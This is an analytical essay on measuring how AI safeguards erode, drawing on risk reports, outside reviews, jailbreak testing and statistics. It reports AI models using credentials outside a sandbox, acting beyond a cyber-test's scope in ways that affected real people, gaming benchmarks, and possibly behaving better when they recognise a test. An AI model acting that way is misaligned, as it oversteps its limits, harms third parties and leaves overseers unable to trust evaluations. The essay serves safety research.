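Developers can make a test less useful by using it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. If it has, scores will keep improving even as they become less informative. Cotra adds that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Without one, nobody can tell how useful a benchmark still is.

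Filters that block dangerous requests are easier to measure because people can attack them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal to build an internal method for finding *jailbreaks*, or ways around such filters. The method had to match the combined results of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The company reported meeting the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system.

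This is evidence of repair, and the company could use the same system to measure erosion. If it kept an old copy of a filter and ran the same automated attack on it each month, any rise in successful jailbreaks could not be due to a better attacker. Publicly shared tricks could cause a rise if researchers regularly added them to the attack, but researchers would have to count that effect separately from improvements in the attacking system itself.

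### Obsolescence: low risk because models are limited

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, so these are the closest available to a series over time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the models had limited capabilities. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

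In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models could not do enough harm, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on unpublished examples, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither.

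In a model of decay, a low hazard rate can have two different causes. A rate of 0.1 percent a year could come from a weak AI model with no working safeguards, or from a strong one with an unprotected rate of 5 percent and a safeguard stock of 3.9. If the weak model's successor has an unprotected rate of 5 percent and still no working safeguards, the hazard rate rises fiftyfold without any safeguard having decayed. A modeller who took the original low rate as proof of a large stock would miss this. METR's review suggests that Anthropic was closer to the first case, so past ratings are weak evidence of how strong its safeguards are or how fast they weaken.

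The protection from limited capability may already be shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that oversight is getting harder as models advance.

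The ratings are too coarse to give a rate of change. If "very low" meant a hazard rate below 0.1 percent a year and "low" meant 0.1 to 1 percent, a move from one to the other could be a small rise from 0.09 to 0.11 percent or a hundredfold rise from 0.01 to 1 percent. Anthropic also wrote in August that its evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating.

### Better test results and two possible explanations

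Some test results have improved sharply rather than decayed. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running code. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If better training explains the whole difference, it added about 2.5 (ln(39 ÷ 3.1)) to the safeguard stock against this behaviour, a large gain within one generation of models.

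Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 were no safer than Mythos 5 but behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, it would produce the same 3.1 percent by recognising 92 percent of the scenarios. The result probably reflects both greater safety and test recognition, but the test alone can't show how much each contributed.

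The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. METR (2026) had already raised the possibility that this awareness weakened the results of alignment tests when it reviewed an earlier model in March 2026.

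Testers could separate the two explanations by building scenarios from records of ordinary work, so that models have fewer clues that they are being tested. If awareness explained most of the improvement, models would do worse in scenarios they were less likely to recognise as tests.

The incidents also led to repairs. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and describes changes the company made within about a month. These companies evidently make repairs after visible failures, but that is less reassuring about failures that nobody sees.

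### More outside scrutiny

Outside evaluators gained much better access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, and it has no veto over what they publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These changes are important evidence against the view of Barkett and colleagues that weak independent oversight is perhaps the most advanced of their four mechanisms in AI.

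In May 2026, an outside review by METR (2026) found problems with the evidence for Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

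The new access has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but other researchers can't check them fully. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Benton's planned move from Anthropic to METR is an example of those ties, but it also gives METR someone who knows what to examine at Anthropic.

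The last of these objections is the strongest. A safeguard that depends on a company's permission can disappear in a day, so a model shouldn't treat it as permanent. But treating it as worthless would be odd, since someone outside the company can at least notice if the access ends.

More scrutiny can also make safety appear to decline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought its models could have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. The count rose by a third because staff had examined more transcripts, not because the models had become more dangerous.

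Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases of similar severity. The first search gives 1 case in 47,000 transcripts, and the second gives 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower mainly because the wider search included many transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible. A useful rate must divide failures by the number of real opportunities to fail. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that most records of AI incidents do not include that number.

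### What a clean record can show

If a safeguard fails in 1 percent of trials, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Seeing 300 trials without a failure therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so it takes 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

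This works only if the failure rate is constant. If the rate instead doubles every 100 trials because the models keep getting stronger, the same clean record is compatible with a rate that began at 0.3 percent and has reached 2.4 percent. Over the next 300 trials, a constant rate would allow for about 3 failures and the doubling rate about 24.

Risk assessments still rely on such records. METR (2026) based its confidence about Claude Opus 4.6 partly on several weeks of use without major incidents. Anthropic argues in its August report that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. This argument resembles the false assurance that Barkett and colleagues describe, but Anthropic also cites other evidence and lists possible sudden changes in larger models as a limitation. Past experience is reasonable evidence when a new model closely resembles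 the old one. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating successful deployments as precedent rather than proof, and asking for new evidence of safety for each generation.

### Scores whose rules change

Regular ratings of AI companies could reveal a trend if the scoring stayed the same. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about their models. Its average score fell 31 percent, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition added new indicators and rated several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. To measure how much the companies themselves changed, one would have to compare only those in both editions, using only the indicators that stayed the same. Even then, the result would measure disclosure,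 which is a safeguard only if someone uses the information.

A repeated risk assessment would give more direct evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR says such company-wide assessments can be repeated periodically and considers them more promising than reviewing single models at release. One edition can't show a trend, but a second edition with the same method and similar access could.

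### Measurements that would give a rate

Each kind of erosion needs a different measurement.

| Kind | Keep the same | Measure repeatedly | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | The AI model and the safeguard's design | How often the safeguard fails after more use or exposure | Protection lost per month or per thousand uses |
| Obsolescence | The safeguard | How often it fails with each new model | Protection lost per unit of capability |
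| Withdrawal | The list of commitments | Whether each revision is stricter or looser | Chance per year of losing a commitment |
| Drift | The written rule | The share of required steps that staff carry out, in random audits | Fall in compliance per year |

Tests for wear and obsolescence should run with the safeguard both on and off. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 40 percent of test runs without a safeguard and in 2 percent with it. The safeguard cuts the rate of dangerous behaviour by a factor of 20, so S is ln 20, or 3.0. A year later, a newer model behaves dangerously in 50 percent of runs without the same safeguard and in 5 percent with it. The factor is now 10 and S is 2.3, a loss of 23 percent. The failure rate with the safeguard on has risen by a factor of 2.5, which combines a factor of 2 from weaker protection and a factor of 1.25 from a more dangerous model.

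The company would also have to keep an unrepaired copy of the safeguard for these tests, because repairs would otherwise hide the decay. If the version in daily use still had an S of 3.0 after the year, 0.7 higher than the unrepaired copy, the difference would show how much protection the repairs had added. The company could then calculate both the decay rate and the repair rate.

The tests would need to be large, because reliably distinguishing a 5 percent failure rate from a 2 percent one takes about 600 runs of each model. The UK AI Security Institute's result for Mythos 5 comes from only 43 runs, so it is compatible with a true rate of about 10 to 35 percent. Even if that rate had doubled or halved by the next test, the change could easily go unnoticed.
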